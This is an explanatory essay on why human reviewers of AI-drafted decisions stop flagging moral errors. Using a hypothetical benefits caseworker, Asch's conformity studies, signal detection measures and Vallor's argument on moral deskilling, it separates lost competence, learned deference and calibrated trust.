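# Why people stop challenging an AI's moral errors: lost moral competence, learned deference or warranted trust

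## Three reasons people stop objecting to an AI's moral errors

Organisations that use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people often have a person check its outputs. This check, usually called human oversight, depends on the reviewer objecting when an output is morally wrong. A moral error is an output that is wrong by a moral standard one can name. A flag is any act that signals an objection to such an error, whether by saying so or by correcting, rejecting or reporting the output. Reviewers may raise fewer flags as they get used to a system, for at least three possible reasons. They may no longer be able to see the errors, they may see them and defer to the system, or they may trust it about as much as it deserves.

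A hypothetical caseworker in a benefits office reviews decisions that an AI system drafts from claimants' files. She either approves each draft or sends it back with a correction. A year ago she sent drafts back regularly. One of them stopped a man's payments because he had missed an interview, although a letter in his file showed that he was in hospital that morning. She called the draft unfair, by the ordinary standard that nobody should lose support over something they could not help, and restored the payments. This year she flags far fewer drafts as unfair. Nobody told her to stop, and her supervisor, who wants to know why, has only the log of her approvals and corrections.

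She may have lost moral competence, the ability to notice what matters in a case and judge for herself whether an output is morally wrong. She used to work from the files, but now she works from drafts that already include reasons, and her skill may have faded from lack of use (this is usually called moral deskilling). If so, she stays silent because she sees nothing to object to, and she would overlook the hospital letter even on a day when the system was down.

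Or she sees the letter and defers. Deference in belief means she gives up her own moral view because she thinks the AI is more likely to be right. It has processed more files than she ever will, and she may have forgotten some rule about hospital stays. Deference in action means she still thinks the draft is unfair but lets it stand, because a correction takes half the morning and nobody answered her earlier ones. Either is learned deference if experience has strengthened it, because the AI was usually right or because objecting was burdensome or useless.

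People may also stop objecting because their trust in the AI is warranted. Calibrated trust means relying on the AI to the degree justified by its error rate, the effort of checking and the harm from missed errors. Suppose the developer repaired the fault that produced drafts like the one about the missed interview. Unfair drafts are now rare, and the caseworker gives the hours she once spent rereading files to claimants who are waiting for a decision. She will miss an unfair draft now and then, and she may be right to accept that. This explanation overlaps with deference in belief, since a caseworker who defers to a system that is right more often than she is may be relying on it as much as she should. Questioning her would not show which explanation applies, because the difference lies in the system's record.

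The log cannot show why she flags fewer drafts. It records only the drafts she flagged, not the unfair ones she let through, so the count would fall whether she had stopped noticing errors or there were fewer errors to notice. The count also does not separate her sensitivity (how well she tells unfair drafts from sound ones) from her threshold (how much evidence she wants before she objects). A full recheck of the files would help somewhat. If it revealed many unfair drafts that she had approved, the supervisor could rule out the idea that there was nothing left to flag, but would still not know why she had approved them.

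### From an error to a flag

To flag an unfair draft, a caseworker has to look at the file, notice that something morally relevant is at stake, judge the draft wrong, trust that judgment over the system's, decide to speak, and have a way to reach someone who can change the decision. If any of these steps fails, the log shows the same approval, whichever step it was.

The psychologist James Rest gave an influential account of the inner part of this sequence. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* sets out his 1986 four-component model, in which moral behaviour comes from the interaction of sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character. Sensitivity is recognising that a moral problem exists and understanding the chain of causes and effects that does the harm. (This differs from the statistical sensitivity just mentioned.) Judgment is deciding which action is most justifiable. Motivation is how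 committed a person is to the moral course, and character is carrying it out and persisting. The table matches the steps with Rest's components and with the explanations.

| Step | Rest's component | How it can fail at the caseworker's desk | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | None | She approves the draft without opening the file | Calibrated trust or learned deference |
| Noticing | Sensitivity | She reads the hospital letter as routine paperwork | Lost competence |
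| Judging | Judgment | She sees that a sick man will lose his income and cannot tell that this is unfair | Lost competence |
| Trusting the judgment | None | She thinks the draft unfair, then decides that the system must know better | Deference in belief, warranted or not |
| Deciding to speak | Motivation | She is sure that the draft is unfair, and she has a queue to clear | Deference in action |
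| Speaking | Character, as far as it depends on her | She gives up on the correction form halfway, or the software has no such form | Deference in action |

Half the table fits Rest's model awkwardly. Looking comes before any of the model's components, and whether there is a working correction form is a fact about the office. Trusting one's own judgment has no separate component either, although an AI's ready-made answer strains this step the most. The row for judging also omits the possibility that the caseworker's moral view has changed. She may have come to believe that missed interviews should cost people money whatever the reason. This differs from lost competence because she can still apply a moral standard.

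The table makes its rows look more separate than they are. The components interact through feedback loops, and *Putting the Pieces Back Together* allows that a failure to act morally may come from a refusal to recognise the moral issue. A caseworker who has decided that objecting is not worth the trouble has some reason not to notice errors she would otherwise have to object to. To others, and possibly to herself, she would look like someone who has lost the ability to notice them.

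Researchers can still measure the components one at a time. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) used the records of 385 people in a dental ethics curriculum that measured each component separately: ethical sensitivity through transcribed responses, moral judgment and motivation through separate scores before and after the course, and implementation through a performance score. These measure moral functioning, but in dentistry and without AI. The benefits office has at best a crude version of the performance score.

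### Yielding to a wrong majority

The classic demonstration that the same behaviour can have different causes comes from a task with no moral content. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, the social psychologist Asch (1956) placed one student at a time in a group that appeared to have come for an eyesight test. Each person said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The other members, usually seven to nine, were working with the experimenter. On twelve of the eighteen rounds they all gave the same wrong answer, off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, and the student, who sat next to last, heard nearly all of them before his turn. The task was easy without the group, as 35 of 37 students who wrote down their answers individually made no mistake on those twelve rounds.

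Asch tested 123 male students from three colleges. They erred in the majority's direction on 36.8 percent of the rounds in which the majority answered wrongly. Twenty-nine students never yielded, and a little over a quarter yielded on eight or more rounds.

An interview followed each session. Asch (1952) explained that it was meant to find out, among other things, whether a student who yielded knew of the majority's effect on him, and whether he abandoned his judgment deliberately or compulsively. The 1956 monograph sorts the answers by whether the student yielded at the "perceptual" level, the level of judgment or the level of action. Later summaries, such as Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, call these distortions of perception, judgment and action.

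Distortion of perception was among the rarest reactions. A few students maintained, apparently sincerely, that all their answers had looked right to them. Asch doubted that the lines had changed in appearance. He thought it more likely that these students had tried to see what the majority saw, become confused, and adopted its answer without admitting it to themselves.

In distortion of judgment, students saw the lines correctly but concluded that they must be mistaken. One who yielded eight times described himself as "visually sure I was right, judged that I certainly was wrong." These students sometimes went along because they did not want to spoil the experiment with answers they thought were inferior.

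In distortion of action, the student saw the lines clearly and did not think the group's judgment was better than his own, but he gave its answer because he could not bear to stand out. Asch's main example of this also went along with the group eight times, so he had the same score as the student who judged himself wrong. He said that agreeing took more effort than disagreeing would have.

Asch illustrates the forms of yielding with chosen cases and does not report how many students yielded in each way. He also concedes that many students did not belong clearly to one group. Even the student he uses as his main example of distortion of action, when asked why he had followed the others, said first that he had probably been wrong and only then that he had not wanted to look a fool.

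Asking people is therefore an uncertain way to find the cause, as Asch's interviews showed. His interviewers asked 58 students whether, and how often, they had gone against their own first choice to answer as the others did. The students who had stayed independent were almost entirely accurate. Of the rest, all but two guessed too low, and the gap grew with the true number. On average the estimates fell short by 4.0. Some students who had followed the majority ten times reported doing so twice. Poor memory does not explain this well, since it should have produced overestimates too, and 49 other students who estimated how often they had disagreed with the group were off by only 0.92 on average. Asch attributed most of the shortfall to an unwillingness to admit something unpleasant, and some of it to real confusion.

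When interviewers later showed some of the same lines, without the group present, to students who had yielded six times or more, the students judged every one correctly. They had not lost the ability to judge lengths. Testing the caseworker without the AI's draft would similarly check whether she has lost her ability to judge, although her skill could have faded over a year, while the students' session had lasted only about twenty minutes.

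### Deference in belief and in action

Distortion of judgment corresponds to deference in belief, and distortion of action to deference in action. Distortion of perception, which is rare, resembles lost competence because the person sincerely reports no error. It differs from lost competence if the person can recognize errors again as soon as the pressure lifts.

People can also defer to others in belief but not in action. Asch describes students who were convinced that the majority was right and they were wrong, but who still reported what they saw. One eighteen-year-old thought that his eyesight or judgment must be at fault and felt tempted to join the others, but he yielded only once. His only reason for holding out was that "the experiment required an accurate answer." A caseworker who suspects that the system's judgment is better than hers could likewise report her disagreement, if she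 saw her job as reporting what she sees in the file and leaving someone else to decide which judgment is right.

The two kinds of deference should respond to different changes in the situation. In 1955, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished informational influence, in which a person takes others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, in which a person tries to meet others' expectations to win favour or avoid ridicule. They hypothesised that normative influence weakens when people believe that nobody can tell which judgment is theirs. If that holds in the benefits office, an anonymous channel would bring out objections from a caseworker who defers in action because she fears how others will react, but not from one who has stopped believing her own objections.

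This evidence applies to AI and moral judgment only by analogy. The students faced a roomful of peers whose opinion of them mattered, whereas a drafting system has no opinion of the caseworker, though her employer does. The students also yielded early or hardly at all, and more than half of those who ever yielded had done so by the second wrong answer. The caseworker's decline took a year, which allows time for learning that a single short session does not. Later replications found effects of different sizes. FORRT's *Conformity* describes a close replication by Franzen and Mader in 2023 in which people again followed a group they knew was wrong, while Simply Psychology mentions a British one from 1980 with almost no conformity.

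It is harder to say whether people hold out better on moral questions. Several of Asch's students thought they would. One who had yielded on every round said he would probably have stood by his own view on a political question. But a few minutes earlier these students had misjudged their own conduct in a simple counting task, and at least one case in the monograph fits their predictions poorly. A student who yielded ten times volunteered that he had marked Dewey on a student election ballot, although he preferred Truman, because he thought Dewey would win.

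### Why the cause matters

If an agency wants the caseworker to start flagging errors again, the right remedy depends on why she stopped. If she has lost competence, she needs practice on files without an AI draft, and someone to tell her what she missed. If she defers in belief, she needs evidence of where the system tends to go wrong, so that she knows when her own judgment deserves more weight. If she defers in action, she already has the judgment but needs a way to submit a correction in a minute and a supervisor who answers it. If her trust is calibrated, the sensible course is to leave her alone and check from time to time that the system still deserves that trust.

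Most of these remedies waste money when applied to the wrong cause. A course in judging lengths would not have helped Asch's students, who could already judge lengths well, and ethics training would do as little for a caseworker who knows that the draft is unfair but expects trouble if she says so. Some remedies do harm. If a caseworker who can no longer tell fair from unfair is urged to speak up more, she may well do so, but she will flag sound drafts about as often as unfair ones, and claimants with correct awards will wait longer for their money. Making a caseworker with calibrated trust recheck every file causes the same delay, and it adds errors where she overrules a system that is right more often than she is. The agency is least likely to discover its mistake when it takes deference for calibrated trust, because it then has no reason to look further, and the man in hospital goes without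 his payments.

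## Telling ability apart from willingness to object, in numbers

The supervisor can't separate the caseworker's sensitivity from her threshold by counting flags alone. She can measure each using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. Here, the signal is a wrong output and the response is a flag. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the theory to people who oversee AI. They argued that it can cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones if someone first chooses a standard of fairness.

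Suppose a panel rechecks every file by the standard that the caseworker applied to the missed interview, so the supervisor knows which drafts were unfair. The hit rate H is the share of unfair drafts that the caseworker flagged rather than approved, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of fair drafts that she flagged. The supervisor needs both rates, because a caseworker who flagged every draft would have a perfect hit rate.

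### From two rates to two measures

The theory assumes that each draft leaves her with an impression of unfairness, strong or weak. Sound drafts mostly leave weak impressions, though a few look bad at first, and some unfair drafts look harmless. Plotted by strength, the impressions from sound drafts form a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. Those from unfair drafts form a second curve of the same width, further to the right. The distance between the two centres is her sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"). If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and she is guessing. She flags a draft when her impression of it is stronger than her threshold, λ, which is a point on the same scale.

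Nobody can observe these impressions, but the supervisor can work out both measures from the two rates. The conversion uses a function called z, which turns a share into a position on a bell curve. For any share p, z(p) is the point that has that share of the curve to its left, counted in standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.5) is 0, while z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.123) is −1.16. The two measures are

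d′ = z(H) − z(F)

λ = −z(F)

How high the threshold should be depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard rule for someone who wants the best average outcome. Applied to the caseworker, it says to flag a draft when an impression that strong is at least β times as common among unfair drafts as among sound ones, where

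β = (sound drafts ÷ unfair drafts) × (cost of a false flag ÷ cost of a missed error)

With two bell curves of equal width, an impression of strength x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as common among unfair drafts. Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the best threshold,

λ* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. When errors become rarer, β rises and so does the best threshold. Someone who reviews a better system should therefore object less readily, even if her eye for unfairness is as good as ever.

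### The caseworker's year in numbers

These figures are invented. Last year the system drafted 1,000 decisions, of which 50 were unfair. The caseworker flagged 40 of the 50, so H was 0.80. She also flagged 117 of the 950 sound drafts, so F was 0.123. Her d′ was therefore 0.84 + 1.16 = 2, and her threshold was 1.16.

Only about a quarter of her 157 flags were right, but a low share is hard to avoid when errors are rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening. If one woman in a hundred has cancer, and a test detects 80 percent of cancers and clears 90 percent of healthy women, only about 7 percent of the women who test positive have cancer.

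Her threshold was the best one if a missed error is about 14 times as bad as a false flag. The odds that a draft was sound were 950 to 50, or 19 to 1, and 19 divided by 14 gives a β of about 1.36. Half of d′ is 1, and half the natural logarithm of 1.36 adds 0.15, so the best threshold is about 1.15. Whether 14 is the right ratio is a moral question, because the answer depends on how much a sick man's income matters compared with half a morning of office work.

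Each remaining row of the table changes one thing about the caseworker or the system and, in the last row, lets her threshold follow.

| This year | Unfair drafts | d′ | λ | Hits | False flags | All flags | Unfair drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As last year | 50 | 2.00 | 1.16 | 40 | 117 | 157 | 10 |
| Lost competence | 50 | 0.905 | 1.16 | 20 | 117 | 137 | 30 |
| Deference | 50 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 20 | 12 | 32 | 30 |
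| Calibrated trust | 10 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 5 | 23 | 28 | 5 |

If she has lost competence, she objects as readily as before but is worse at telling unfair drafts from sound ones, so she still sends back 117 sound drafts and catches only 20 unfair ones. If she defers, she can tell the drafts apart as well as ever but wants far more evidence before she objects, so she again catches 20 unfair drafts but sends back only 12 sound ones. Claimants fare equally badly either way, since she approves 30 unfair drafts, but the number of sound drafts she sends back distinguishes the two causes.

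In the case of calibrated trust, the developer has repaired the system and only 10 drafts in 1,000 are unfair. The odds that a draft is sound are now 99 to 1, which raises the best threshold to 1.98. At that threshold she catches only half of the unfair drafts, which may look like negligence. Her old threshold would have caught 8 of the 10, but it would also have sent back 122 sound drafts, 99 more than the new one does. At a ratio of 14 false flags to one catch, the three extra catches would justify only 42 more false flags.

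In the table, the number of flags also falls only a little when sensitivity alone declines. A caseworker who could no longer tell the drafts apart at all would still flag 12.3 percent of them, or 123 drafts, at the old threshold. If she knew that her sensitivity had fallen to the level in the second row, her best response would be to lower her threshold to about 0.80. She would then send back around 200 sound drafts in order to catch 27 unfair ones. A loss of sensitivity alone therefore can't explain a fall from 157 flags to about 30. Either her threshold has risen, or something has weakened her impressions of every draft.

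That second possibility matters for lost competence because a caseworker who no longer notices hospital letters at all will have fewer false flags as well as fewer hits. Anyone who looked only at her false flags might then think she was deferring. Calculating d′ is safer because it falls when she gets worse at telling the two kinds of draft apart, whatever happens to her threshold.

People's thresholds can shift with no clear change in their sensitivity, at least in a task with no moral content. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. One group worked alone, three received recommendations that were right 70 percent of the time, each in a different format, and a fifth could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups,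 but people in all three groups with recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people who worked alone. People who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d′ but did not set a different threshold. The experiment shows that a reviewer's accuracy can stay much the same while the kind of mistake she makes changes. It does not show that recommendations silence objections, because it measured the threshold for saying that a theme was present, not the threshold for objecting to the AI.

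### Why someone has to measure the AI's error rate

The log shows nearly the same number of flags under deference as under calibrated trust, 32 and 28 respectively. Checking those flags would be little work for the supervisor because there are so few. She would find that 20 of the 32 were right under deference and 5 of the 28 under calibrated trust.

Even that would not settle the matter. A caseworker would produce the same 5 hits and 23 false flags as the one with calibrated trust if she still faced 50 unfair drafts but her d′ had dropped to about 0.7 and she had grown more reluctant to object. She would approve 45 unfair drafts a year, compared with the other's five. Telling them apart requires finding out how many of the system's drafts are unfair, including those that nobody flagged. A panel could do this without rechecking every draft. In a random sample of 200 approved drafts, it would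 find about six unfair ones if the caseworker defers as in the table, and about one if her trust is calibrated.

The formula gives the best threshold for a reviewer, but people do not reliably reach it. von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from an AI tool. Participants were worse at matching their reliance to whether the advice was right when the tool had been trained on data with too many dengue cases. The study also examined base rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to how common something is. This was a small study of medical classification, so it applies to moral errors only by analogy. Still, it gives a supervisor some reason not to assume that a caseworker's threshold has followed the system's error rate just because both have changed.

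### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

A threshold can be slightly or badly wrong, and a count of errors does not show how much loss it causes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to measure both kinds of failure on a common scale. It separates reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. "Discrimination" here means telling cases apart, not treating groups of people unfairly.

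Their method requires the person's judgment from before she saw the AI's recommendation. Her reliance level is the share of their disagreements in which she goes with the AI. Suppose the caseworker judges files herself before she opens the drafts, and she and the system disagree on 100 of them. The system is right in 70 and she is right in 30. The baseline is 70, because she would get more right by always following the system than by always following herself. If the files contain enough information to show who is right each time, a perfect reasoner would get all 100 right, which is the benchmark. She and the system could therefore gain at most 30 correct cases over the baseline by working together.

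In fact she follows the system in 80 cases. It is right in 60 of those, and she is right in 10 of the 20 where she overrules it, so she gets 70 right, the same as if she had always followed the system. Guo and colleagues compare her with a perfect reasoner who must also follow the system exactly 80 times. That person would follow it in all 70 cases where it was right and in 10 where it was wrong, and would get 90 right. The caseworker's excessive reliance accounts for 10 of the 30 cases she gets wrong, a reliance loss of one third. The other 20 come from following and overruling the system in the wrong places, a discrimination loss of two thirds. If she only trusted the system less, she could recover at most the 10 cases lost to excessive reliance.

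Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had given people an AI's answers to questions from the admission test for American law schools, with various explanations. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to be more sceptical would therefore have helped them little, but they might have gained a good deal from help in recognising the questions the AI gets wrong.

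In another reanalysis, the two losses moved in different directions. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw an algorithm's prediction before making their own, while others predicted first and then revised. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought their overall reliance closer to the right level without making them better at spotting the algorithm's mistakes. A prediction of rearrest can lead to a defendant losing his freedom, but the researchers scored only its accuracy and did not ask whether treating him that way was morally wrong.

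Reliance loss corresponds roughly to a badly placed threshold and discrimination loss to limited sensitivity, but Guo and colleagues measure both by how much worse they make people's decisions. They acknowledge that trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. They also note that discrimination loss may arise because a person misjudges either how likely the AI is to be right or how likely she is to be right herself. The caseworker who thinks she must have forgotten some rule about hospital stays could be making either mistake.

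### A model of taking advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined this focus on disagreements with signal detection theory. They counted accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. This is the reverse of flagging, where a hit means rejecting a wrong output. The reversal leaves d′ unchanged but changes the sign of the readiness measure, because someone who accepts advice easily rarely objects. Berger and colleagues measured readiness by response bias, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is zero for someone who leans neither way and positive for someone who tends to reject advice.

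The model assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. The final decision can then be right in three ways. Both may have been right from the start. The person may have been right and rejected wrong advice, or she may have been wrong and accepted correct advice. If p is the person's accuracy alone and q is the AI's, and the two err independently, the accuracy of the final decision is

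pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

Berger and colleagues applied the model to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos, news headlines and rearrest. None measured whether people recognised a moral error. When the AI disagreed with them, people accepted its advice in 34 percent of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong. These pooled figures give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6 towards rejecting advice, which means that people tended to stick to their own answers and were not very good at recognising when to change them.

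These people deferred too little, which is the opposite of what the supervisor suspects. But in six of the ten datasets, participants had first answered without the advice, so they had a position to defend. The caseworker starts from the system's draft and may never form her own view. The people in these datasets also hadn't spent a year learning that objections go unanswered.

The model can also be used to work out when it makes sense for people to accept more advice even if they can't judge it. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. If they had accepted all of its advice, H and F would both have been 1, and the formula gives an accuracy of 87 percent. In another dataset, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative and were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent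 for the AI. Their bias was already close to neutral, so further gains depended on better discrimination. Whether a low number of objections is sensible or harmful can therefore depend on whether the people or the AI are right more often.

Accuracy is a questionable measure for moral errors because it counts every mistake equally. Berger and colleagues recommend that the person and the AI judge independently, with a second person deciding when they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time, while people who had received the answer as advice rejected it 80 percent of the time. An agency for which a missed error is 14 times as bad as a false flag might reasonably turn down a procedure that is more accurate on average but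 lets more of the AI's errors through.

### What the measures cannot separate

d′ measures how well the caseworker tells drafts apart, which depends on more than her moral competence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists badly designed screens, too little time, and lapses of attention or motivation among the things that can stop an overseer from detecting the relevant cues. Suppose the caseworker's ability and threshold are the same as last year, but she now opens only half of the files and approves the rest unread. She would catch 20 unfair drafts and send back 59 sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a threshold of about 1.5. Judged by these figures, she would seem less able and more reluctant to object than last year, although neither is true of the files she reads.

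The formulas also assume that impressions of unfair drafts vary as much as impressions of sound ones. Real moral errors may vary more, since some are glaring and others subtle. If the curve for unfair drafts were one and a half times as wide, with its centre still at 2, last year's threshold would give a calculated d′ of 1.7, and raising the threshold to 2.25 would increase it to 2.1. A caseworker who had only grown more reluctant to object would therefore appear more perceptive, and a real decline in perceptiveness could be missed.

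The hit rate in the last row of the table is also unreliable because it rests on only ten unfair drafts. If she had caught three or seven of them instead of five, her calculated d′ would be about 1.5 or 2.5. If she had caught all ten, H would be 1 and z(H) would be infinite. Researchers commonly avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases before dividing. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does this when measuring how well people recognise AI teammates. The correction makes the calculation possible but adds no information. As a system improves and makes fewer real errors, those errors provide less evidence about the person who checks it, which is a reason for an agency to insert known errors of its own.

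All of these figures depend on the panel and the caseworker using the same moral standard, and on that standard staying the same from year to year. If her moral view has changed, she will approve drafts that the panel counts as unfair, and her d′ will fall even if she applies her new view without error. The law may not supply a fixed standard either. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses the example of hiring to ask whether an employer's overseers must adopt the AI provider's interpretation of fairness. It argues that bias from automation is much harder to establish in an overseer when the correct answer may change. Signal detection theory cannot settle which standard should count.

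A more basic ambiguity is that two people can use the same threshold, and flag the same 32 drafts, for different reasons. A threshold of 2.25 is too high for the deferring caseworker, but it would be best for someone who believed that only about six drafts in 1,000 were unfair. It would also be best for someone who knew that 50 were unfair but to whom a missed error mattered only about one and a half times as much as a false flag. The first person has deferred in belief, because she trusts the system more than it deserves. The second may be deferring in action. If every correction takes her half a morning and loses her some goodwill, false flags become worse for her and hits less rewarding.

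A third caseworker might keep her old threshold but discount every impression of unfairness by about 1.1 because the system flagged nothing wrong, and she too would flag the same drafts. The same problem arises in research on animals that choose between options with different rewards. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* notes that a larger reward could move the criterion for a choice, or move the evidence the opposite way, and the animal would choose the same option. A supervisor who wants to know whether the caseworker disbelieves her own objections or keeps them to herself needs other evidence, such as what she says in private about a draft she has approved.

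## The view that people can no longer see the errors

A caseworker who sees nothing wrong with an unfair draft has no objection to it, even in private. Several philosophers think that AI could leave people unable to see such errors by taking over the decisions from which they learn to judge. Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, writes that if people hand enough complex decisions to AI, very few of them may still be able to perceive its mistakes. The philosopher Shannon Vallor made the best-known argument for this view, which was about soldiers.

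### Vallor's argument

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) follows Aristotle in treating virtues such as honesty and courage as settled habits of acting well. Moral skill is the practical knowledge that these habits require. A person has the skill without the virtue if she does not reliably act on what she knows, or acts on it for the wrong reasons. An example is a caseworker who sees that a draft is unfair but lets it stand. Vallor worries instead about people who sincerely want to do right but do not know how.

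On this account, people acquire moral skill only through practice. A learner starts by following someone who already has the skill, then makes many decisions of her own and is corrected by more experienced people. Vallor thinks ethics textbooks and legal briefings cannot replace this practice. She doubts that war games can, because war games lack the gravity of real decisions. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, quotes a 2015 version of the argument in which Vallor says soldiers cannot acquire virtues in a classroom or even a simulator.

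Automation removes chances to practice. If a weapon selects its own targets, soldiers no longer decide when force is justified. Even if a person can still veto the machine's choices, doing so exercises much less skill than the job the machine took over. In 2013, some systems already gave the operator only a fraction of a second to object, and Vallor expected one person to supervise dozens or hundreds of machines. She thought such supervisors might have even less discretion than air traffic controllers.

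So the skill fades in people who had it and does not form in those who come after them. This matters for oversight because, Vallor argues, nobody is fit to overrule a decision without having learned to make decisions of that kind. She imagines software that counter-attacks when someone breaks into a government network, while a person approves or rejects each counter-attack. She asks where that person would have learned what a proportionate response is if people no longer make these decisions themselves.

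Vallor grants for the sake of argument that machines may come to judge better than the best-trained soldiers. She thinks the loss of human moral competence would matter even then, much as people regret the loss of a craft when factories can make the same goods.

Vallor says that whether automation has this effect is an empirical question that depends on how people use the particular technology. She notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding tasks. She also accepts that legalistic templates and decision trees can relieve people of moral judgment without any AI. A benefits office may well have used such tools for decades, so some of the caseworker's loss could predate the system that drafts her decisions.

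### Practice outside work

Hovd objects that Vallor's argument works only if military virtue is unlike any other virtue and people can learn it only in war. If a soldier's courage is a form of ordinary courage, a moderately virtuous person already has most of what she needs and only has to learn how to apply it in a new situation. Hovd adds that the average modern soldier sees too little war for it to be the main source of moral habits.

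Vallor's own example of military virtue is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who tried to stop the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968 by landing between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops. Hovd points out that Thompson grew up in a family that valued integrity and denounced the racism around it, and that he had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. One biography is not enough to establish which experiences led Thompson to intervene, but his makes it hard to believe that only the military ones did.

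The objection is probably stronger in a benefits office than in an army. Outside work, the caseworker still applies much the same standard of fairness to her children and friends as she did to the missed interview. She is more likely to lose her knowledge of how unfairness shows up in a file, for example that a claimant who stops answering letters may be ill rather than uncooperative. Hovd allows for such gaps, since people may need new practical skills to apply their character to an unfamiliar situation. Office workers may therefore lose only part of their moral skill.

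Rebera and Wood (2025) offer drone pilots in Ukraine as a counterexample, arguing that the pilots' moral performance shows that martial virtues still play a crucial role in wartime decisions. But these pilots still fly the drones, so the example is better evidence that soldiers can keep their moral skill at a distance from the fighting than that they can keep it after handing over the decisions.

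Hovd accepts that ethical deskilling is possible, but thinks it most likely comes from technology's effect on an institution's capacity to act, rather than from its members' character. If new software left the caseworker no way to correct a draft, the office would become worse at treating people fairly even though her own moral competence was intact.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Ess warns of people who have forgotten what it means to pursue human autonomy "or never learned in the first place". The same two possibilities exist in the benefits office. The caseworker judged files without help before the system arrived, so she could lose that skill. A colleague who joined this spring has always had a draft in front of him when deciding a case, so if he flags few errors, that is not a decline from an earlier habit.

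The difference affects what a supervisor can find in the records. If the experienced caseworker's skill has faded, her sensitivity will be lower than it was last year. The newcomer has no earlier figure, so his weakness would show up only in a comparison with people who trained before the system came, or in the figures for the whole office. Suppose ten reviewers each catch 80 percent of unfair drafts, and newcomers who catch 40 percent replace five of them. The office now catches 60 percent, although nobody in it has lost any ability.

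Vallor's sources support the worry about newcomers better than the worry about experienced staff. She quotes Aristotle's requirement that a virtuous act come from "a firm and unchangeable character". If virtue includes moral skill and does not change once formed, a virtuous person should not lose that skill in a year of reading drafts. Few people may be virtuous in this demanding sense, and half-formed skills may fade more easily, but we cannot infer from Aristotle's definition of virtue how quickly skills decay.

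Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, expects the loss to take longer. On this account, soldiers slacken once autonomous weapons take over, and military ethics decline because soldiers normally acquire the relevant virtues through repeated practice on the job. A decline that takes years and depends on new people replacing old ones would better explain why a profession stops challenging errors than why one person suddenly flags fewer of them.

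### Noticing and reasoning

Rest's model separates noticing a moral problem from judging what to do about it, and a person might lose one ability and keep the other. Hovd retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger whose sniper team was watching the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2004. A girl of five or six, acting as a spotter for Taliban fighters, came towards them with some goats. Under the laws of war she counted as a combatant and was a lawful target. When the team later discussed the failed mission, nobody brought up shooting her. They all knew it would have been wrong without anyone having to argue the point.

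Wood and Rebera (2026) write in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a virtuous person usually sees what a situation calls for, and works through rules only when that is unclear. They warn that a targeting system could correctly identify a lawful target but miss the facts that make it doubtful whether anyone should attack it. A reviewer who had lost the ability to see what a situation calls for would miss the same facts. She could check that the system had followed the rules and find nothing to object to.

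A failure to notice explains silence better than a failure to reason does. If the caseworker still noticed the relevant facts but weighed them badly, she would question sound drafts as well as flawed ones, and might not flag many fewer overall. If she no longer notices those facts, she has nothing to weigh, so she raises no doubts. If she saw nothing odd in half of the files but judged the rest as well as ever, her figures in the invented example would be the same as if she had left half of the files unopened.

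She would still raise 79 flags. Deference or calibrated trust would produce about 30 in the same example. For lost perception to do the same, she would have to overlook whatever is odd in four files out of five, a drastic loss after one year for someone who used to be good at the work. Lost perception might explain part of a steep fall, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

A supervisor could check which ability has failed by giving the caseworker the whole file of the man in hospital and asking whether anything about the draft troubles her. If she says no, the supervisor can point to the date on the hospital letter. If she then explains at once why the draft is unfair, she can still reason about fairness but has trouble noticing unfairness. If she still cannot say why the date matters, she has a more serious problem, unless her moral view has changed.

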